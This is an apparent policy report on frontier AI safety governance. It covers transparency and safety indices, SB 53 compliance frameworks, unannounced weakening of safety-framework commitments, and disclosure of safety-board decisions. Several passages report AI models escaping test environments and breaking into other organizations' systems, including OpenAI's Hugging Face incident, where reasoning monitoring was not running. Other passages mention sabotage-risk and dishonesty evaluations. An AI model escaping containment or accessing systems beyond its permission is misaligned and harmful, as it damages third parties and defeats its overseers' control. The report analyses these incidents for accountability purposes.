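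*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, appeared in December 2025. The thirteen companies averaged 41 out of 100, with IBM highest, according to the project's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports a 17-point drop in the average transparency score. The team had changed the indicators, making several of them harder, and had added DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, which it had never scored before. Some of the drop probably comes from these changes, and the averages alone cannot separate their effect from a real decline.

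The index is also aging. Its scores are partly based on OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Grok 3, which newer models have since replaced. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted their own reports, and the index team had to write the other six, including Anthropic's.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) judges how responsibly companies behave as well as what they publish. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June and sent a survey to nine companies, five of which answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, choosing their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

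| Company | Overall, summer 2026 | Overall, winter 2025 | Safety frameworks only, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F |
| Mistral | F | Not graded | F |

OpenAI's fall is tiny. Its score of 2.28 is just under the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+, and one passage of the report still lists it as a C+. xAI fell further, from fourth place to seventh, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. The new edition also added indicators on safety incidents and military work, so its overall grades are not fully comparable with earlier ones.

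Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had published no safety framework, but each got a D- in the frameworks column, partly because reviewers gave them credit for having safety teams. xAI had published a framework and got a D, only a third of a grade higher.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with another finding, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier promises to pause development. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still received the best grade for its framework, a B-, but the grade alone does not reveal this criticism.

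The transparency and safety indices can disagree about a company because the first rewards disclosure, while the second counts benchmark results, protections for whistleblowers and harm to users. A developer that published full details of terrible practices could therefore do well on the transparency index and fail the safety index. IBM leads the transparency index but does not appear in the safety index or among the twelve companies whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored.

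It also has two indicators that measure a company's relations with campaigners more than its safety. One is whether the company answered the institute's own survey, and the other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to ban superintelligence development until scientists agree it is safe.

The safety index is only a partly independent check on SaferAI's work, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators for frameworks and drew on its evidence. But the institute's experts did their own grading, and their ranking differs slightly. For example, they put Google DeepMind above Meta.

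### One policy for the public, another for the law

Since California's SB 53 passed, Anthropic and OpenAI have each kept one voluntary safety framework and another written to satisfy the law.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. It covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It also explains how the company tests models, protects their weights and responds to incidents. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a voluntary statement of best practice, even where it "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" legal requirements.

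SaferAI's researchers chose to score version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive. It received the highest score in their table, but Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and has since replaced that version.

Anthropic also argued in its announcement that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their safety practices as competition intensified. Two months later, it revised its voluntary policy to remove its promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic explained the change publicly and at length, but SB 53's duty to publish a justification for material changes did not clearly apply, because the voluntary policy was outside the compliance regime.

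OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework and lists four differences. Readers can partly check that list against the passages of the Preparedness Framework that Stelling and colleagues quote and describe.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework, according to the critics | Frontier Governance Framework, according to the critics | What Stelling and colleagues found in the Preparedness Framework |
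|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping development | OpenAI stops once a model reaches Critical capability | No such commitment | A commitment to "halt further development", but none to withdraw a model already in use |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties on evaluations and safeguard tests | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" | Outside safeguard tests only if OpenAI thinks them necessary and good testing is available |
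| Safety Advisory Group (OpenAI staff who review risk) | It determines whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether safeguards suffice | No such responsibility | It makes recommendations, and company leaders can decide without it |
| Models used inside the company | Covered | Mostly not covered | Not discussed |

The critics overstate how firmly the older document committed OpenAI to outside testing and the advisory group, since its wording already let OpenAI avoid both. The loss of the promise to stop development is more serious, assuming the critics have read the new document correctly.

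The treatment of internal models may matter most. Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 requires frameworks to cover internal use. If OpenAI's compliance document deals mainly with external release, it may not comply with the law.

There is a reasonable case for keeping a company's most ambitious safety policy separate from its legal document. If the state could fine the company over that policy, the company would probably weaken it. A separate legal document lets the safety staff keep setting more ambitious goals in public. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed promises can create liability, but they argue that frameworks are supposed to provide this accountability.

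Their reply is persuasive for any promise a company uses to reassure the public. With two documents, the most relevant content can end up in the policy that officials have less power to enforce. A reader also has to read both to work out which one governs a particular decision. The arrangement would be easier to defend if each developer published a list of the commitments that appear only in its voluntary policy.

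### Redaction and omission

Developers have good reasons to want the redactions that SB 53 allows. A detailed account of how a company protects its model weights would help a thief, and a full report on testing a model for biological weapons capabilities could show an attacker which steps the model is good at. Microsoft, for instance, promises to publish its risk findings "with care taken to minimize information hazards".

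Some companies offer fuller versions to selected readers. xAI wrote that it "may" give unredacted publications to vetted outside testers or government agencies, which leaves the choice with xAI. G42 promised more detailed information to the government of the United Arab Emirates. This can work well if the readers are independent and free to report what they think.

Companies differ widely in how much security detail they consider safe to publish. Amazon described its security measures in nearly three pages of its framework, including the encryption standards it uses, and got the highest score for protecting model weights, 74 percent. xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" and scored zero. Since a company as large as Amazon publishes this much, a rival that claims it must keep similar facts secret should explain why to readers.

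xAI's sentence also shows why the redaction rules may matter less than they seem to. It contains nothing to black out. A redaction is visible, and the law requires some account of it, but a developer that writes a vague sentence in the first place leaves no mark on the page and has nothing to justify. Because developers write their own frameworks, omission is usually the easier way to keep a secret.

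A reader of a redacted document can check whether it still states the threshold, who decides, and what happens when the threshold is crossed. These should normally be visible, since none of them would help an attacker much. The stated reason for a redaction should also fit the missing material. "Trade secret" is a plausible reason to withhold a training method, but it would be an odd reason to withhold the name of a committee. A reader can also compare the document with the company's earlier versions and system cards to see whether the company has already published what it now withholds. Only someone who has seen the hidden test results can judge whether they support the company's conclusion.

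### Good documents and bad conduct

Stelling and colleagues warn that they scored documents at face value, so a careful company that writes little would score too low and a careless one with detailed promises would score too high. They also checked whether a process existed but could not judge its quality, so a company can earn points for a clear capability threshold that it has set too high to catch anything.

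xAI is an example of the gap between text and conduct. It was among the top scorers for promising to publish its risk assessments, but it had released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card. The Future of Life Institute looks at conduct as well as documents and has a related problem. It cannot verify most of what companies report and has to assume that official statements are true.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had come second in SaferAI's assessment, and reviewers for the safety index, which used evidence up to seven weeks before the disclosure, had ranked it first for risk assessment. Assessors scoring a framework could not have detected that OpenAI's monitoring of the models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", as the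 company later acknowledged, according to Not For Private Gain.

Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organizations' systems without permission. The companies with the best documents tend to have the most capable models, and therefore more chances for this kind of accident, and they may also be more willing to report one. These incidents therefore don't show that good frameworks do harm or make no difference. But an outsider who had used the rankings to decide which developers needed watching would have chosen the wrong ones.

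A reviewer could get closer to measuring a company's conduct by listing every dated or conditional promise in its framework and looking for public proof that the company kept each one. The reviewer would have to mark many entries "unknown". The entry for OpenAI's yearly review of its Preparedness Framework would have been blank from April 2026.

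## Whether readers are told what changed in a framework

A list of a company's promises goes out of date when the company revises its framework. By July 2026, Anthropic had published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and xAI had published five versions of its framework. Few people will compare two long documents line by line, so most readers depend on the company's account of what it changed. Those accounts omit much, and the laws on revising frameworks do not clearly require them to be complete.

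### What a company must publish when it revises

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the part of SB 53 that covers frameworks, gives a developer that makes a "material modification" 30 days to publish the new text with a "justification". New York's amended act, as the State Senate printed it, uses the same words, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the same duty in Illinois. SB 53 doesn't define "material modification" or set a standard for the justification, so a company could write that its thinking on risk had matured without saying which commitments it had removed.

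The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to the EU Code of Practice to include a changelog with every framework update, describing "how and why" the framework changed, along with a version number and a date. Signatories must reassess their frameworks at least every twelve months, or sooner if, for example, a serious incident suggests the framework is inadequate. They must give the AI Office unredacted access to any update within five business days of approving it.

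A company could describe "how" its framework changed with one line per theme, without listing each promise that changed. The public may also never see the changelog, since the Code does not always require companies to publish even a summary.

### Tracing 710 commitments

In September 2026, Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute measured how completely companies report changes to their frameworks. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of the frameworks (43 files) from the twelve developers that SaferAI had scored, plus nine related documents. Seven of the developers had revised their frameworks at least once. Zhu traced twelve revisions in full, which produced 710 commitments to compare.

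A commitment is any statement in which a company commits itself to a practice, even a statement as weak as "we may consult experts". Zhu checked each commitment in the old version against the new version and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Zhu also recorded new commitments. A commitment that became stronger in one way and weaker in another counted as weakened.

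A change is material if it alters a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how strongly the company is bound, what it will disclose, or what follows from a result. Rewording that keeps the same force doesn't count. Dropping an item from a list counts if the list is introduced by "including", but not if it is introduced by "for example", because then the list only illustrates a rule.

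Zhu then classified each change by what a reader would learn from the company's account of the revision alone. A change is "announced" if the reader would know the direction in which the commitment, or a class of commitments containing it, had changed. It is "partially announced" if the account identifies the subject of the change but not its direction or substance. It is "silent" if the account doesn't identify the change even in general terms.

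The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account does not identify. It has two forms, depending on how partial announcements count:

- strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Microsoft made 21 material changes in its February 2026 revision. Its changelog, which has six items and fewer than 300 words, fully announced 3 of them, partially announced 5 and omitted 13. The omission rate is therefore (13 + 5) ÷ 21 = 0.86 under the strict measure, which counts partial announcements as omissions, and 13 ÷ 21 = 0.62 under the lenient measure, which does not.

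One of the five partial announcements concerned how often Microsoft discusses improvements to the framework. The company had promised to do so every six months and now promises every twelve. In the changelog, it mentions "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", which would leave most readers unsure whether the discussions had become more or less frequent.

### What the accounts leave out

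Eight of the twelve revisions came with some account from the company of what had changed. Together they contained 392 material changes. The companies did not mention 118 of these and only partially announced another 134, giving the general subject but leaving readers to find the change themselves. The lenient rate, which counts only the unmentioned changes, is 30 percent (95 percent confidence interval 26 to 35). The strict rate, which counts all 252 unmentioned or partially announced changes, is 64 percent (59 to 69).

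| Revision | Words in the account | Material changes | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 4,710 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 14,274 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 1,971 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 863 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
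| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 358 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 1,353 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 291 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 2,139 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |

Longer accounts did not reliably identify a larger share of the changes. Anthropic identified a smaller share in its 14,000 words on version 3.0 than Google DeepMind did in its 358 words on version 3.1. Itemized changelogs did slightly better than narrative announcements, with strict rates of 61 and 70 percent, but with so few revisions the gap could easily be due to chance. Accounts with more separate items also tended to have lower rates, but this link almost disappears when the number of items is divided by the number of changes, so it is only weak evidence.

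Anthropic's account of what changed in version 3.0, published in February 2026, is long and fairly candid but omits a lot. Zhu counts the removal of Anthropic's promise to pause unilaterally as an announced change. But the account omits that Anthropic also dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It also doesn't link Anthropic's promises to audit its own security to the separate compliance document that now contains them.

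The old policy also required a full assessment when a model's "effective compute", a measure of training effort, had grown fourfold, or after six months of further improvements. Anthropic announced a new schedule of risk reports every three to six months but did not tell readers that it had removed the fourfold trigger. Zhu calls this a partial announcement.

A change classed as "announced" may have been disclosed only in general terms. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework contained a commitment to delete model weights in some security situations, and version 3.0 does not. Anthropic's post does not mention deletion, but it says the company was moving to "more realistic unilateral commitments", and Zhu eventually decided that this was enough to count the change as announced.

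Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework changed a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its definitions. The old version described progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates", while the new one says only "from historical rates". A critic could have used the old wording to argue that a doubling of the pace had crossed the threshold, but the new wording gives no figure or period for comparison. The old threshold also covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up research, while the new one covers a model that "has been used", so a model with the ability may no longer meet the threshold until somebody uses it for that purpose.

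### Weakened commitments

Across all twelve revisions, companies made 306 material changes to existing commitments, and 230 of them (75 percent) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. The share is 70 percent without the changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment. Companies usually loosened the existing commitments they changed, but this doesn't show that the frameworks became weaker overall, because the figures exclude 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. With those included, the 230 changes make up slightly under half of all material changes.

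On the strict measure, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, against 52 percent of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, which counts only changes the companies didn't mention at all, the rates were nearly equal, at 33 and 30 percent. The strict rates differ more because companies that weakened a promise more often named the subject without saying which way the promise had moved.

Zhu thinks this fits the decoupling of policy from practice better than accidental omission, which should affect good and bad news equally. The evidence is rather thin. The gap appears in seven of the eight revisions published with an account of the changes, but four of those seven contained four strengthenings or fewer. The companies also did not fully announce 62 percent of their new commitments, most of which they would presumably want people to know about. Zhu does not infer a motive and notes that the people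 who write changelogs may simply champion the new material.

SB 53's duty to publish a justification does not seem to have made developers' accounts of what changed more complete. The strict rate was 60 percent for the three revisions before January 2026 and 67 percent for the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show what effect the law had, and one of the five was to Anthropic's voluntary policy, which the duty may not have covered.

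### No account, or nothing to check it against

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, as far as Zhu could find. The June 2026 revision alone made 44 material changes. In one of them, xAI replaced a numerical condition for deploying a model, a dishonesty rate below one in two on a test called MASK, with general criteria for acceptable risk.

If the June changes amounted to a "material modification" under SB 53, xAI had until about the end of July to publish a justification. xAI may have published one that Zhu missed, or may argue that the changes were not material. California's attorney general could reasonably ask xAI which of these is the case.

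The silent revision rate also makes a company that explains nothing look better, because the rate can be calculated only if the company gives an account of its changes. The 64 percent figure therefore excludes xAI's 88 changes. Counting them all as silent would raise the strict rate to about 71 percent.

Zhu found nine cases in which a company replaced a framework file without changing its version number. Most were trivial corrections. But in March 2025, Meta replaced version 1.1 of its framework with a different text that was also labelled version 1.1. Meta deleted the words "match or", so the framework no longer covered models that only matched the most capable ones. It also reworded the condition for withholding a model.

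Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy SB 53, includes a changelog covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. But when Zhu looked, Anthropic had removed the first three versions from its website. They were the only documents in the study that Zhu could not retrieve.

In the March 2026 entry, Anthropic says it revised its risk tiers in all four categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". The June entry records new thresholds for automated AI research and for chemical and biological weapons. Without the earlier texts, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic raised or lowered these thresholds. Old versions of Anthropic's voluntary policy remain available, so changes to it are easier to check than changes to the framework that the state can enforce.

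### How far to trust the figures

Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. A Claude model did the first pass, and Zhu then examined 244 of the 710 entries individually and accepted the rest after a spot check. Three more runs of the same model differed from Zhu's codes on 249 entries. Zhu re-examined those entries, and fresh copies of the model recoded them. Zhu wrote the coding rules, knew the hypothesis and settled the disagreements. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies under study.

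Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty entries. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material, but much less on whether a company had announced them. Their scores on that question were 0.59 and 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Both are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partially announced.

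The re-examination lowered the strict rate only slightly, from 67 to 64 percent. The lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 percent, mainly because Zhu moved many changes from "silent" to "partially announced". The strict rate is therefore steadier, though a vague mention counts as no mention under it.

The results also depend on how finely Zhu divided the text. If a company announces a change to a whole section in general terms, splitting that section into ten commitments can turn one omission into ten. Counting by section instead gives a strict rate of 49 percent and a lenient rate of 20 percent, meaning that the companies mentioned none of the changes in one altered section out of five.

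Eight revisions by six companies are also a small sample for comparing companies or types of account. Zhu had only an English summary page for Naver's 2024 framework, so some old commitments look new. Zhu had no figures from other industries, such as banking or health care, so it's unclear whether two-thirds is unusually high.

### A duty to list the changes

Zhu proposes that developers list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthened or weakened the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. A redline, a marked-up copy showing every insertion and deletion, would also satisfy the duty. Anthropic already publishes redlines for some revisions of its voluntary policy, but it didn't for version 3.0, the largest revision.

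Zhu tested one of these redlines, for the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1. It marked all five material changes, including two that Anthropic had either left out of its written accounts or mentioned without saying which way they went. That revision was small, with fifteen edited passages. A redline of a complete rewrite would mark most of the text, leaving readers with nearly as much work as comparing the two documents themselves.

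Companies could comply with either version of the duty without making important changes clear to readers. A redline marks a changed comma and a deleted safeguard in the same way. A list depends on the company's judgment of what is material, and a company could call a looser threshold a "clarification". Some changes, including the 54 in the study that made a commitment both stronger and weaker, can't be labeled simply as one or the other. The duty would also be easiest to meet for companies with vague frameworks, because they would have few changes to definite promises to report.

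A list of changes is harder to make misleading than a justification. Anyone with both versions of the framework can check the list for missing items, whereas a developer can write a sincere justification that leaves out a change. California also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Under that rule, a claim that a weakened promise was "strengthened" would be much easier to challenge than a paragraph about evolving threat models.

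The best arrangement would probably combine a short list of material changes, a redline, and a requirement to keep every old version online. SB 53 does not require developers to keep old versions online, and without them readers cannot check the list or the redline. The arrangement should take little effort, since a company revising its own document can produce a redline with ordinary software.

New York could act first, because from January 2027 its new office will be able to require all three by regulation. In Europe, the AI Office already receives the full text of every signatory's updates, so it could compare the versions and ask a company about any change missing from its changelog.

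## Disclosure of what safety boards decide

Decision disclosure means publishing what a safety governance body decided, when, and why. When a developer trains a model that may be dangerous, a person or committee has to decide whether to release it and on what conditions. Publishing these decisions would show how the company applies its safety framework, which even a complete list of changes to the framework leaves out. No current law clearly requires decision disclosure, and no leading developer does it routinely.

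A company can disclose that its safety board exists, what powers it has, what it has decided, and why, including who disagreed. Readers can use a list of members to learn whom to ask, and a description of the board's powers to learn whether it could stop a release. They need its decisions to learn whether it ever has, and its reasons to judge whether it was right.

### The powers of OpenAI's committee

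The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of OpenAI's nonprofit board is the best-documented case, because two state governments negotiated over its powers. OpenAI started as a nonprofit, which later set up a company to raise money and sell products. In October 2025 that company became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit whose directors must also pursue a stated public mission. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the OpenAI MOU, records what the company promised in return.

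OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if the model falls below the thresholds in OpenAI's own framework. An outsider therefore cannot work out what the committee decided from the framework and the model's test scores.

Under the MOU, the nonprofit and the for-profit company must also sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, in line with its practice before the restructuring. OpenAI has not published the contract or described that earlier practice. Not For Private Gain points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows what it counts as a "safety and security" action. A model release presumably qualifies, but a contract with the Pentagon may not. The group wants OpenAI to disclose whether the SSC reviewed the Pentagon contract it signed.

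Under a separate promise, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not investors' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. Whether a decision complies depends on why the directors made it. Approving a release because the safeguards are good would comply, but approving the same release because a rival is about to launch probably would not. Outsiders therefore cannot check compliance unless they see the directors' reasons.

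The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the same powers and calls the SSC "a critical decision maker" on safety. Both states also secured the right of the SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, to attend every meeting of the for-profit company's board and receive the information its directors get, although he is not a director.

### What the Attorney General learns and what the public learns

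Most of the MOU's disclosure duties run to the California Attorney General.

| Information | To the Attorney General | To the public |
|---|---|---|
| The contract behind the SSC's approval right | Promptly, with any material amendments | No duty |
| Material changes to the SSC's authority | Advance notice | No duty |
| OpenAI's operations and progress toward its mission | Meetings with senior company staff every quarter, and with a nonprofit board committee twice a year | A report at least once a year |
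| A change of control, of the company's mission or of the nonprofit's right to appoint directors | 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents | No duty |
| A particular decision of the SSC | No duty | No duty |

The last row is surprising because OpenAI must warn the state before it weakens the SSC, but need not tell the state when the SSC blocks a model or approves one over objections. The Attorney General can raise such decisions at the regular meetings, but the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee attends those, and the MOU does not require anyone from the SSC to come.

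If the state's account is right, these meetings have not kept it well informed. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had a standing invitation to ask questions but still resorted to subpoenas. In November 2026 he sued both the company and the nonprofit over cyberattacks by OpenAI's models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI disputes this, and a spokesperson said the company had engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

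### Two formal delays

Most of what the public knows about the SSC's decisions came out incidentally. In May 2026 Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit over OpenAI's shift toward operating for profit. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which he said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that on many other occasions the committee's requests for information or more data before its final review had also ended up delaying a model. He said the company had not pushed back.

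Kolter's testimony is fairly good evidence that the SSC does more than approve whatever reaches it, because he gave it under oath in front of lawyers for both OpenAI and its opponents.

He did not say publicly when or why the delays happened, or which models they affected. Two delays would suggest a demanding committee if it had held five reviews, but a relaxed one if it had held fifty. The delays may have lasted a day or three months. OpenAI's own safety staff may already have wanted more time, in which case the committee only agreed with them. The company's lack of pushback could mean that it respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked for anything that would be a significant burden.

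If the committee usually slows a release informally, by asking for more data, a list of its formal votes would leave out most of its influence.

The July 2026 Hugging Face incident is OpenAI's most serious known failure. OpenAI said the SSC would oversee the company's investigation, but it has not disclosed whether the committee had heard about the earlier escapes from test environments or, if so, what it did.

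It is also unclear how much the committee could have done. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works for them full-time. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign's assessment one year after the MOU, concedes only that the SSC "technically exists on paper". It overstates the MOU by claiming that the nonprofit must staff the committee properly. The MOU requires the for-profit company to supply resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, and lets the nonprofit's board decide if the two disagree. The board could therefore insist on staff for the SSC, but outsiders can't tell whether it has asked for any.

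### The annual report

The only regular public disclosure in the MOU is a report "at least annually" on the company's progress toward its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had published no such report by September 2026. The MOU sets no calendar date, but the first full year since the restructuring ended in late October. It is unclear whether a report has appeared since, or what the first one says about the SSC.

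The reports required under the MOU may not disclose what the committee decides. They are meant to "demonstrate" progress, and the for-profit company, which the committee is supposed to oversee, is responsible for them. OpenAI could fill a report with medical research, new users and charitable grants and never mention a model it held back.

Not For Private Gain lists eight topics that the report should cover. Several concern the SSC: what falls under its approval right, when and how it has used its authority, how OpenAI informed it of safety incidents, and what staff and money it has, with figures that readers can compare from year to year. The group also asks whether the committee's contractual rights would survive a stock market listing, which OpenAI is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner. OpenAI could easily supply all of this, apart from a few security details.

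### Other developers' boards

Anthropic's equivalent is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Information about the trust's powers became much easier to find in October 2026, when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, it is meant to have five trustees with expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security.

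The trust can replace directors who fail to stop a model, but unlike the SSC, it cannot stop one itself. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that it also cannot directly dismiss the chief executive. The seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, argues that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

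Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists the committee's members as Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Readers can't tell from share classes and names whether the trust or the committee has ever questioned a release.

Anthropic does publish a good deal of reasoning elsewhere. Its voluntary policy calls for regular Risk Reports, in which the company argues that the risks from its models are acceptable. The policy also provides for outside experts to review some of these reports with few or no redactions. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on whether its Claude Opus 4 model might sabotage the company's work, along with a review by METR. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disputed parts of the argument. Anthropic also released a critique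 by one of its internal teams, which is close to publishing a dissent.

OpenAI has disclosed that its committee delayed two models but not why. Anthropic has published its reasons at length, but the public does not know what the trust or the board committee thought of them.

The other large developers disclose less. The table describes their safety bodies as of 2025, based on the companies' own frameworks and public statements. Some companies have since revised their frameworks.

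| Body | Members | Powers | Decisions | Reasons and dissents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SSC | Named | Summarized in the MOU, contract unpublished | Two delays, without dates or models | None |
| Anthropic's trust | Named | Elects and removes most directors | Its choice of directors | None from the trust itself |
| Google DeepMind's two safety councils | Leaders named | Described in general terms | None | None |
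| Meta's "leadership team" | Not named | Approves a model or asks for more testing or safeguards | None | None |
| Microsoft's executive officers | Identified by role | Take the final decision, or delegate it | None | None |
| xAI's "risk owners" | Not named | Responsible for reducing particular risks | None | None |

Google, Meta and xAI have since promised in the White House accord to give an independent board committee a role. If they do, the table will list more names and powers, but its two right-hand columns may not change.

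A stock market listing would add one useful disclosure duty. American securities rules require a listed company to report a director's departure within four business days, and to describe the disagreement if the director resigned over the company's operations, policies or practices. The rule would cover a member of Anthropic's safety and risk committee who resigned over a reckless release, but not a trustee, because trustees are not directors. If OpenAI's for-profit company listed its shares, the rule would not cover Kolter, because he is not a director of that company. This arrangement keeps him independent of the company, but it also means the company would not have to disclose his resignation letter.

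### The case against publication

A company that can announce a dangerous capability or an escaped agent can usually also announce that its safety committee met about it. OpenAI has already disclosed that its Astra model reached its "Critical" level for cyber capability. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that the company has also promised to disclose incidents involving its models "even when significance is uncertain". Announcing a decision can still be risky. If OpenAI announced that the SSC had delayed a model because the model can find unknown flaws in software that hospitals use, thieves would know which model was worth stealing, and attackers would know that its safeguards were unfinished. But the danger lies mostly in the technical details, and it fades once the company has fixed the problem.

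The risk of lawsuits is harder to address. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's public assurances about safety as evidence that the company misled people. Plaintiffs in any later case would rely heavily on a published note saying that the committee approved a model over one member's warning, so lawyers would advise members to write bland reasons and keep their doubts to themselves.

Keeping the record private protects a company less than it seems to, because courts can order the company to hand over its records and can question its directors, as Kolter's testimony shows. Bonta also counts OpenAI's lack of transparency against it. Still, a published record would save plaintiffs a lot of work, and many potential plaintiffs would never get as far as a court order. Legislators could reduce this legal risk by limiting the use of published dissents as proof of negligence. Courts already apply a similar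 rule to repairs. If a shop fixes its stairs after a customer falls, the customer generally can't use the repair as proof that the stairs were unsafe.

The objection about candor is the most serious because it concerns the quality of the decisions. A committee member who expects the public to read her words may stop asking naive questions or avoid changing her mind. Central banks provide good evidence on this.

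### What happened when the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee sets American interest rates. Its staff taped meetings to help them write the minutes, and members generally believed that nobody kept the recordings in any lasting form. In October 1993 the chairman, Alan Greenspan, told Congress that transcripts of past meetings existed. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish transcripts of past and future meetings after a five-year delay. Members who had spoken in private for years now knew that historians, journalists and future employers would be able to read what they said.

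Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used this change as a natural experiment in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018). They expected publication to have two opposing effects. Members might prepare better, because a poor contribution would embarrass them (discipline), but they might also avoid unusual opinions and stay close to the chairman (conformity).

Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with veterans, because the economy and the membership also changed after 1993 and a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead. Newer members have more need to build a reputation, so publication should affect them more. If their behavior changed more than the veterans' did, publication is a likely cause. The researchers measured behavior by tracking which topics each member raised, using software that sorts words into topics by how often they occur together.

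Hansen and colleagues found evidence of both discipline and conformity. When the committee discussed the state of the economy, newer members covered more topics and cited more figures, which suggests they had prepared more. When it discussed what to do about interest rates, they took less part in the back-and-forth and kept closer to Greenspan's topics. Hansen and colleagues also measured influence by checking whether the topics a member raised came up in what others said later. They found that newer members became more influential after 1993, and they conclude that the gain in discipline probably outweighed the loss from conformity.

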